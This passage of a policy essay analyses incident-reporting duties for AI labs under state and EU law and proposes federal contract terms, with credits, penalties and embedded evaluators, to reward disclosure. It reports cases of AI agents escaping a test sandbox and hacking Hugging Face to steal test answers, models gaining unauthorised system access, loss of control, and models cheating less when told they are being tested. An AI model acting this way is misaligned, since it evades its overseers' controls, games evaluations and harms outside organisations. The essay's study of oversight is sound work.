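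The amounts recovered show a similar pattern. Defence contractors returned a little over $200 million in the first decade of mandatory disclosure, according to Bloomberg's *Defense Contractors Return $200 Million in Self-Reporting Waste*. The voluntary programme had recovered about $215 million in its first eight years, after GAO's correction. If contractors kept reporting at close to the early mandatory rate, the voluntary programme's total came from far fewer disclosures. Mandatory disclosure may have saved more by deterring fraud, but neither total would include those savings.

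GSA contractors made 59 disclosures between December 2008 and May 2012. By then, Miller's office had recovered $3.4 million and referred only one disclosure for possible litigation. Most contractors described the problem as overbilling, and some did not mention the disclosure rule, because they feared that admitting to credible evidence of fraud would hurt them in court. The office judged each disclosure by its facts, regardless of how the contractor described it. The Oak Ridge contractor that labeled a welder's death a personnel safety matter would have fared worse under that approach.

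### Comparing the credit with the sanction

One commenter in 2008 argued that punishing firms for not disclosing crimes would not work, because a firm that disclosed a crime would still face punishment for it, while one that kept quiet might escape punishment altogether.

The reporting condition shows when this is right. Suppose a firm has overcharged the government by $1 million. It would pay $2 million if it disclosed and $3 million if it stayed silent and was caught. Leaving aside other costs, disclosure pays only if the chance of detection is at least 67 percent. If a firm that was caught would also lose $17 million in profit through debarment, disclosure pays once that chance reaches 10 percent. In this example, the threat of debarment encourages disclosure far more than the credit does, as the ten-day penalty did in the nuclear example.

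A duty to disclose can also change how a firm's internal argument over disclosure turns out. One agency's inspector general thought it would give honest employees leverage over colleagues who wanted to protect the company. A manager who discloses because the contract requires it is also less exposed to shareholder criticism than one who discloses voluntarily. Opponents predicted that employees would report less to their own managers if they knew the company had to pass everything on to the government. Both effects are plausible, and the disclosure counts cannot separate them.

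Credit for self-reporting still matters when disclosure is mandatory, because a firm that expects the same treatment whether or not it reports has a strong incentive to decide that its evidence is not yet credible enough to require disclosure.

### Suppliers the government cannot replace

The calculation assumes that the government would debar the firm, which is doubtful if nobody else can do the work. In 1985, 100 contractors received 70 percent of the Defense Department's contract money, and some of them had few competitors or none. The rules let an agency head keep buying from a debarred firm for a "compelling reason". Officials are also supposed to use debarment to protect the government, not to punish, so they may decide against it if the firm has since reformed.

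None of the disclosures to Miller's office had led to a referral for suspension or debarment, although one of the firms was suspended after an indictment on related facts. This is good evidence that disclosing was fairly safe, but it cannot show how often the government punishes firms for failing to disclose, because it covers only firms that came forward.

However, the threat of debarment can encourage disclosure even when debarment is unlikely. If the firm in the example thought it had only a one in ten chance of debarment, it would disclose once the chance of detection reached 43 percent. With the same chance of debarment, a firm with $170 million in profit at stake would disclose once the chance of detection reached 10 percent. Large suppliers are harder to debar, but they also have more to lose. The threat fails only when a supplier is so important that it can assume its chance of debarment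 is close to zero, and the threshold then returns to 67 percent.

The procurement rules have also long allowed officials to debar a single division, or the individual managers who took part in the misconduct or knew of it, instead of the whole company. Losing one manager rarely stops a contractor from delivering, so the government can credibly threaten to debar managers even at a sole supplier. Unlike a fine on the company, this also penalizes the people who decide whether to disclose.

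The government can also seek triple damages without finding another supplier, because it can sue a firm and keep buying from it. Whistleblowers make such a suit more likely, and they have no reason to care whether the government can replace the firm. One Defense Department official told GAO that whistleblower suits are a check on contractors' honesty.

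## What AI labs must already report to governments

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI labs to report certain safety failures, and the European Union has its own rules. A federal contract would have to account for these duties, which in most cases apply only after someone has died or suffered harm.

### Which incidents labs must report

California's law, SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

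1. Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

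A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

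New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define an incident in the same words. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

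*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had required incident reports for general-purpose AI before these two laws. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. These companies must report any incident that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights.

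| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that there was an incident, or having enough facts to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after having enough facts to reasonably believe there was an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
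| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

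All three states also require a lab to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Labs have less room to delay under the New York and Illinois deadlines than nuclear contractors have, because the 72 hours can start before a lab has decided whether an incident occurred. EPA's 21-day period can also start before a company has decided whether a violation occurred. In California, the period starts when the lab "discovers" the incident, and the law doesn't define "discovers."

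The state penalties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must also report, but these laws set no penalty if it doesn't. The penalty for large developers is small. A lab that just passes the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than California can fine it for hiding an incident.

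New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, and the state has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The number of incidents labs have reported is not yet public. California's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

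### Dangerous capabilities found in testing

If a lab tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, none of the three states requires the lab to file an incident report, because the model has not harmed or deceived anyone. The European definition of an incident also requires some harm or a breach.

Wei and Heim distinguish hazards, which are dangerous conditions in a system, from near misses and from events that cause harm. The virus-making capability is a hazard. The state laws mostly cover harm, although the fourth kind of incident could include some near misses. The nuclear reporting thresholds start much earlier, with hazards such as too much radioactive material in one building.

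The state might still hear about the capability in other ways. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model, normally every three months. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, though it can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The European code requires a company to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time it releases the model.

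These duties leave gaps. A lab that finds the capability just after sending its quarterly summary could wait three months to report it. A lab that never releases the model or uses it internally may never have to report the capability. California also lets the lab choose a different schedule if it is "reasonable", while in New York the state's office must agree to the change.

A lab that has made no assessment also has nothing to summarise. Each state requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and can penalise them for not following it, much as the Department of Energy can fine a contractor for ignoring its own quality assurance programme. But the lab decides how demanding its framework is. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that companies have a reason to skip a risk assessment or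 do it badly if it triggers a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for it. Coors had the same reason to avoid assessing itself.

An Illinois law may reduce this problem from 2028, when it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will see unredacted documents and assess the lab's internal controls. However, the audit covers the lab's framework and published reports, and the law does not require the auditor to check whether the lab reported its incidents. An auditor could therefore find the lab's paperwork in order without making the kind of check that the Inspector General made at Oak Ridge.

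Employees can tell the government about dangers that their employer doesn't have to report. In California and Illinois, a lab may not punish staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. A lab that doesn't report the virus-making capability therefore risks having the employees who found it report it themselves.

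### No reduction for labs that report themselves

None of the three states offers a lab a lower penalty for reporting its own failure. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. An attorney general could decide not to sue a candid lab, or could settle for less, but the lab has no schedule of discounts to rely on. The European AI Act has no fixed discount either, although the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

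The state laws do not penalise the incident itself. A lab whose model causes an accident owes no penalty under SB 53 if it followed its framework and reported on time. But if the lab broke its framework, the report could expose it to a penalty by revealing the breach.

The reporting condition from the nuclear case also applies here. Suppose a lab would owe $1 million for breaking its framework and another $1 million if California found that it had also hidden the incident. With no other costs, reporting pays if the chance of detection is at least 50 percent. Suppose also that a product would be delayed whether the lab reported the incident or the state discovered it, and that the delay would cost $10 million, about a week's revenue for a lab at the $500 million threshold. Reporting would then pay only if the chance of detection were at least about 92 percent. The lab might report anyway,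 to protect its reputation lawfully or because its staff insist, but the penalty gives it little reason to.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had done it during an internal test.

According to Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently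 without being instructed to.

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, so California's was the only state law that could have required a report. The breach caused no death or injury and only limited financial loss, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth has several parts, and Arnold and Llerena found doubt about each:

- **Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and OpenAI has not said whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
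- **The test exception.** The agents were in a test, but one designed to measure hacking in a controlled environment. It was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception probably doesn't apply.
- **Catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy, because a breach with so little damage is a long way from mass injury or $1 billion in losses.

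They may be giving the last point too much weight. California's definition of catastrophic risk mentions both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, and the agents did both. Their actions fell short of the definition only in scale, and the law requires evidence of increased risk, not of a catastrophe. Still, a lab's lawyers could reasonably argue against reporting, and the law leaves the initial decision to the lab. Mission Local took the firmer view that the law did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

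The European code might have fitted the case better, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to report them. OpenAI has signed the code, but it is voluntary, and how it applies to unreleased models is less clear.

Even if SB 53 applied, it would have given officials little information. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event counts as an incident, a short description, and whether the lab was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, such as how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, whether similar things had happened before, and what it would change before restarting the tests. A nuclear contractor's NTS report must include the main corrective actions, and the department checks them before the case closes. SB 53 requires neither, although New York's office can ask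 for more information after an incident.

OpenAI would probably have earned little credit under the Department of Energy's rules, because the victim, Hugging Face, had already made the attack public. It might have earned some for identifying itself as the source, if Hugging Face could not have worked that out.

### What disclosure led to

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state sued the company on 16 November. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had started investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

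The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI then refused to give details, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

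Under SB 53, losing control of a model is an incident only if it causes death or injury. So even if the figure is right, OpenAI may not have had to report any of the 80 on that ground.

Other labs could draw two lessons from the suit. The first is that a number a company gives an investigator can end up in a complaint against it. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. The second is that partial disclosure is dangerous, since the state's grievance is largely that OpenAI withheld information. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. OpenAI had no rule specifying how much credit it would have received for full disclosure.

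### Federal contracts and testing agreements

The US federal government has mostly relied on access to models rather than a duty to report. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on capabilities and risks. The announcement did not mention any duty for the labs to report failures they found themselves. Testing can still encourage disclosure, because a lab has less reason to hide a capability that government testers may find anyway.

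California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a lab. A contract that only required a second report would not conflict with it, but one that forbade the lab to tell anyone else about a finding probably would, and California might then not learn about the finding. New York's Act has no such exception.

A lab would probably have to report twice, once under its contract and once under state law. All three states can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules if the federal requirements are at least as strict, but a contract is none of these. Even under an accepted federal rule, New York requires a copy of each report at the same time as the federal government gets it.

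### An early warning system for capabilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a system for reporting dangerous capabilities that have not yet hurt anyone, which the state laws largely leave out. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it.

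In their system, anyone who finds such a capability, usually the lab, reports it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator passes the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. For example, if a lab found before release that its model was unusually good at attacking power grids, the government and the lab could use the model to find and repair the grids' weaknesses first. The report would then have a practical use besides enforcement, which would give the lab more reason to send it early.

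The weak point is the definition of a dangerous capability. Many experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues said that existing definitions were too vague. Labs that feared liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while labs unsure of their legal protection might report too little. Nuclear contractors still misclassify problems even though they have a long list of thresholds, some with exact quantities.

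The proposal would have built on an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report test results to the federal government. O'Brien and colleagues already thought that system had problems, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. States have since passed laws that require incident reports to state agencies. Arnold and Llerena doubt that such agencies can make much use of national security information, and criticise state laws that restrict passing on labs' internal risk assessments. New York's office may share summaries of these assessments with other governments' agencies. California's law expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports but has no similar provision for the summaries.

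### Who should receive the reports

Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicines and dams. They compared the systems on seven points: the purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards.

Wei and Heim found that a reporting system usually serves either to learn from failures or to hold companies accountable, and rarely both. If fear of fines keeps companies from using a regulator's voluntary system, no one will learn much from it. As an example of a system designed for learning, they cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not. NASA can promise anonymity and some protection from liability, so people trust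 it more. Wei and Heim add that regulators may not want to hear about incidents that make the regulators themselves look bad. They suggest running several systems, each with one purpose.

The Department of Energy's programme is one of the few that try to do both. Contractors file reports despite the threat of a fine, but some have also recorded nuclear safety problems only as suggestions, as one would expect from Wei and Heim's argument.

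California comes closest of the states to the aviation model, because its labs report to an emergency office that cannot fine them. The separation is incomplete, since the law also lets the attorney general pass on incident reports, which implies that the attorney general can see them. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general. Illinois labs must report directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them for a penalty.

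## How a contract could reward an AI lab for disclosure

A government that buys AI models can tell a lab in advance what it gains by reporting, which the state reporting laws don't do. It can write into the contract what the lab must disclose, who receives the report and what happens afterwards. This section proposes terms for such a contract. Many of them come from the nuclear programme, EPA's audit policy and other people's proposals, and some are new.

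### Breaches, safety failures and dangerous capabilities

A lab might have to disclose a breach of the contract, such as skipping a test it had promised to run before every update, or a safety failure that happened even though it had met every requirement. It might also have found a dangerous capability in a model that has harmed nobody and does not breach the contract.

Anthropic has published examples of a safety failure and of a dangerous capability. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help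 someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A customer would be unlikely to forbid this capability in a contract, because much of the same knowledge makes a model useful to chemists.

A reduced penalty can reward only the disclosure of a breach. In the reporting condition, the credit is a share of the ordinary fine, so a lab that has breached nothing has no fine to reduce. The condition shrinks to

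D ≤ p(H + D).

The government can lower D, what the lab loses by disclosing, by paying for delays and promising not to blame the lab. It can create H, the penalty for concealment, by setting a deadline for reports and penalising a lab that knowingly misses it. It can also raise p, the probability of detection, by putting its own people, or people it trusts, where they can see what the lab sees.

One event can involve all of these. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, the attack was a safety failure, and it revealed that the agents could find and exploit an unknown software flaw. It would probably also have breached any contract that required a secure sandbox. The lab should be able to file one report and have the government deal with each part under the terms that apply to it. Otherwise, fear of a penalty for the insecure sandbox could keep the lab from reporting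 the capability.

### The terms and where they come from

| Term | Existing source | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| List of reportable matters | Nuclear reporting thresholds, which include hazards | Covers capabilities that breach nothing |
| Deadlines | EPA's rule on when the period starts, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Different deadlines for different matters |
| Independent recipient | The Office of Enforcement, and the proposed coordinator for dangerous capabilities | One office receives reports and another decides penalties |
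| Credit for finding a breach before an incident | Nuclear mitigation, and Arlen and Kraakman's separate rewards | A fixed share for running agreed tests |
| No credit for wilful or repeated breaches | The nuclear programme and EPA | A narrower meaning of "repeated" |
| Daily penalty for known concealment | The nuclear programme | Automatic, with a discount for late disclosure |
| Payment for delay and repair | None | The whole term |
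| Limits on other uses of a report | Aviation safety reporting | Covers fees and later contracts |

### What the lab reports, and when

The list should cover every large model the lab trains or runs during the contract, even if the government hasn't bought it. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so a list limited to delivered products would have missed it.

A contract could use the thresholds for dangerous capabilities that labs already publish. But labs revise these thresholds. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for automated AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. The contract should therefore fix the thresholds on the day of signing and allow changes only if both sides agree. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the National Institute of Standards and Technology or an outside body lead work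 on a common vocabulary for these reports, which would save each agency from inventing its own.

Even with a fixed threshold, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a lab had to report only after concluding that its model had crossed the threshold, it could delay reporting by putting off that conclusion, as nuclear contractors can. The contract should instead follow EPA's rule and start the reporting period once any employee has reasonable grounds to think the model has crossed the threshold.

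The lab would have 72 hours to report a safety failure that affected outsiders, seven days to report a dangerous capability and 21 days to report anything else on the list. The 72-hour limit would let a lab send much the same report to New York or Illinois. The seven-day limit is a compromise, because a lab usually needs time to repeat a surprising test, but the people who would have to defend against the capability also need time. As in the Noncompliance Tracking System, the first report could be short, and the lab would update it as it learned more.

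### Who receives the report

The buying agency needs to hear about a danger at once, but it shouldn't judge the lab's report, because its work may depend on the model. The contract would name one office to receive reports and a different official, outside the buying programme, to decide penalties and credit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive the reports, since it has testing agreements with labs. It relies on the labs' goodwill, which is a good reason not to have it set penalties too.

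The recipient can also offer the lab information in return. Wei and Heim describe the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no regulatory role. The board lets outside experts and interested parties join its investigations, and they are more willing to take part because they get access to information about the incident. An AI recipient could similarly send labs anonymised accounts of one another's failures. Wei and Heim note that sharing safety hazards is essential to learning from them but that sharing security weaknesses carries risks, so the recipient would have to hold back some details.

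Reports of dangerous capabilities must also reach somebody who can act on them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend choosing lead agencies for the working groups of defenders beforehand. A report about attacks on power grids would not have to wait while departments argued over who should handle it.

### Credit for a breach

The contract would set a base penalty for a breach and let the lab earn all of it back. Correcting the problem would earn back 50 percent, as in the nuclear programme, but the other half would be split equally between running the agreed tests properly and reporting on time. A lab that tested diligently and still had an accident would keep some credit for its testing, which most nuclear contractors would not.

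The reporting share would depend on the lab finding the breach before an incident revealed it. The contract could use the Department of Energy's definition of a "condition", which is a noncompliance revealed by an observation, an assessment or an analysis of warning signs before an event could reveal it. A breach discovered only because the model had attacked someone would not qualify, but further breaches that the lab found while investigating the attack would.

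A lab would get no credit if its managers had knowingly ordered or tolerated the breach, or if the breach repeated an earlier one. For AI models, repetition needs a narrow definition. Anthropic attributed the cybersecurity incidents partly to its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and said it had described both problems in earlier system cards. Nobody can yet remove such behaviour reliably, so under a broad definition nearly every later incident of this sort, at any lab, would count as a repeat. The lab should lose credit for failing to make a correction it had promised, but not merely because a model misbehaved in a familiar way.

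### A daily penalty for known concealment

If managers knew of a reportable matter and the lab had not reported it by the deadline, a daily penalty would begin. Unlike the penalties for extra days in the nuclear programme, this one would be automatic, so the lab would know in advance that it would apply.

A daily penalty can discourage a lab that has already missed the deadline from coming forward. Suppose the rate is $1 million a day, the lab has hidden a finding for 30 days, and the chance of detection is 30 percent. If the lab discloses the finding, it owes $30 million for certain. If it stays silent, its expected cost from the penalty so far is only $9 million. Charging a late discloser a quarter of the accumulated sum, or $7.5 million, would make disclosure cheaper than silence, leaving other costs aside. The lab would still pay more than if it had reported on time.

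American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract sum meant to punish one side rather than estimate the other side's loss, so the government would probably be safer setting the money aside as a fee that the lab earns by reporting on time. Congress could also create a statutory penalty, as it did for nuclear contractors. The government could keep debarment for the worst cases.

### Payment for delay and repair

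Unlike most nuclear contractors, a lab that sells access to a model at a fixed price has to pay for repairs itself. It may also face a hold, a period in which it doesn't release or sell the model while the government and the lab deal with the danger.

Under the contract, the government would pay three quarters of the lab's documented loss from a hold and of the cost of repairs. It would pay, up to a limit, only for holds that the recipient ordered, and never for a delay that the lab's own breach caused. Because the lab would bear the remaining quarter, it would have a reason to keep the hold short and not to invent one.

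### Limits on other uses of the report

A nuclear contractor can lose part of its fee over a violation it reported, and the contract with an AI lab should also prevent this. If the lab reported a safety failure or a capability on time, the agency could not use the report to cut the lab's fee, lower its performance rating or reject its next bid.

The protection would cover the report but not the underlying facts, so the agency could still use anything it learned about the failure from its own tests. The agency could also stop using a dangerous model at any time, because the government should not have to keep running a risk just because the lab reported it.

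An agency can make this promise only for itself. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on what the state says the company's own officials told it, and a federal contract would not normally prevent such a suit, nor would it stop an injured person from suing. Congress could extend the protection by law, but until it did, a lab's lawyers would be right to treat the protection as partial.

### What the concealment penalty would have to be

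Suppose a lab finds a dangerous capability, and reporting it would trigger a hold that costs the lab $40 million. If the lab stays silent, the government has a 30 percent chance of finding out. The lab has not breached the contract, so it owes no ordinary penalty, which has the same effect as full credit.

Reporting costs $40 million for certain. Silence costs 0.3 × (H + $40 million) on average. The two are equal when

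H = $40 million × 0.7 / 0.3,

which is about $93 million. Any smaller penalty leaves silence cheaper.

Now suppose the government pays three quarters of the loss from every hold, even if the lab had concealed the capability. The lab then loses $10 million from a hold in either case, and a penalty of about $23 million is enough. If evaluators working inside the lab also double the chance of detection to 60 percent, a penalty of about $7 million is enough.

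The government could also refuse to pay a lab that had concealed the capability. Concealing it would then cost the lab $12 million on average even without a penalty, compared with $10 million for reporting it. The table gives the smallest penalty that would make reporting cheaper than concealment under each arrangement.

| Who gets three quarters of the loss | 10% chance of detection | 30% chance | 60% chance |
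|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No lab | $360 million | $93 million | $27 million |
| Every lab under a hold | $90 million | $23 million | $7 million |
| Only labs that reported | $60 million | None | None |

The "none" entries for paying only the labs that report are correct only if the hold still costs a concealing lab the full $40 million when the government learns of the capability. By then the lab may have replaced the model, and a hold on an old model might cost it nothing. In that case, with a 30 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about $33 million. The contract should therefore keep a substantial penalty even if it pays only the labs that report.

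These are also break-even figures, and fewer than half of Murphy and Stranlund's students disclosed violations when the credit was set at break-even. A government would have to set the credit well above these figures to be reasonably sure that the lab would disclose a violation.

The nuclear programme's penalties would be far too small for an AI lab. OpenAI had annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion at the end of November (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The $262,000 base penalty for the most serious nuclear violations equals less than three minutes of that revenue, while the $93 million in the example equals about 16 hours.

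At that scale, most agencies could not afford to compensate a lab for a broad hold. Stopping all of OpenAI's sales for a week would cost it nearly $1 billion, and three quarters of that would exceed the budget of many government programmes. The recipient should order the narrowest hold that deals with the danger, such as blocking one kind of request or delaying one version. A narrow hold costs the government less and gives the lab less reason to hide the finding.

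### Evaluators inside the lab

Raising the probability of detection makes every other term cheaper. One way to raise it is to embed evaluators in the labs, one of five elements of the legislation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had described these evaluators as a team from outside the company that would have the same kind of access as employees, check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. The essay compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

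Anthropic has started to do this voluntarily. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced in October that it was giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

There is a little evidence that outsiders help a lab detect its own failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one case. Anthropic had found the three incidents it reported in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test. The search missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for a review by METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for the review was enough to uncover it. One case cannot show that evaluators would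 double the probability of detection, and the 60 percent in the example is only an assumption.

An evaluator whom the lab chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic is paying Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A government customer could choose and pay the evaluators itself, though this would be expensive. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges there that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so the contract would have to set both.

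The evaluators' right to publish has been disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Terms have varied even for one evaluator, METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their whole review, although it removed nothing. For the review METR published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

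A contract can avoid much of this argument by separating reporting from publication. The evaluators would tell the government recipient everything relevant to safety, and the parties would settle separately what the public sees. The evaluators' freedom to talk to staff matters just as much. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion was to have lab employees observe the evaluators at work. An employee with doubts about a model would probably say less with a colleague from management in the room.

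The contract also has to cover breaches that an evaluator finds before the lab does. Losing all credit for these would give the lab's staff a reason to withhold information from the evaluators, but if the lab lost none, it could leave the searching to them. Under the split credit, the lab would lose the share for finding and reporting the breach but could still earn the shares for testing and correction.

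### What a lab may not know about its own models

Payments and penalties cannot make a lab disclose a failure it has not detected, and models are becoming harder to test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that one model often considered that it might be under evaluation. If a model acts differently when it detects a test, the lab's test results may look better than the model's conduct in ordinary use.

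A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere.

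Labs can more easily measure how often a model treats a situation as a test than what effect this has. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Anthropic lists as one limit of its risk assessment that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

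A fair contract would therefore penalise a lab for hiding what it knew and for skipping agreed tests, but not for honestly missing something. It would also not rely on the lab's tests alone. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 for hacking skills with internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found and published this itself. A government customer should keep some ability to run such tests itself, with better containment.

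The contract could also reward the lab for searching its records, including records of ordinary use where privacy rules allow. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and internal work. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This offers some reassurance, although it relies on one of the company's own models to recognise misconduct by others. It also shows that a lab can search far more records than the staff at Oak Ridge could have.

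### How a lab could game the terms

Paying a lab to report a dangerous capability does not remove its incentive to avoid testing for one. Suppose the model in the example has the dangerous capability, but the lab never tests for it, so the government has only a 10 percent chance of finding out. Even if the government pays nothing towards the hold, not testing costs the lab an average of $4 million, compared with $10 million for testing and reporting.

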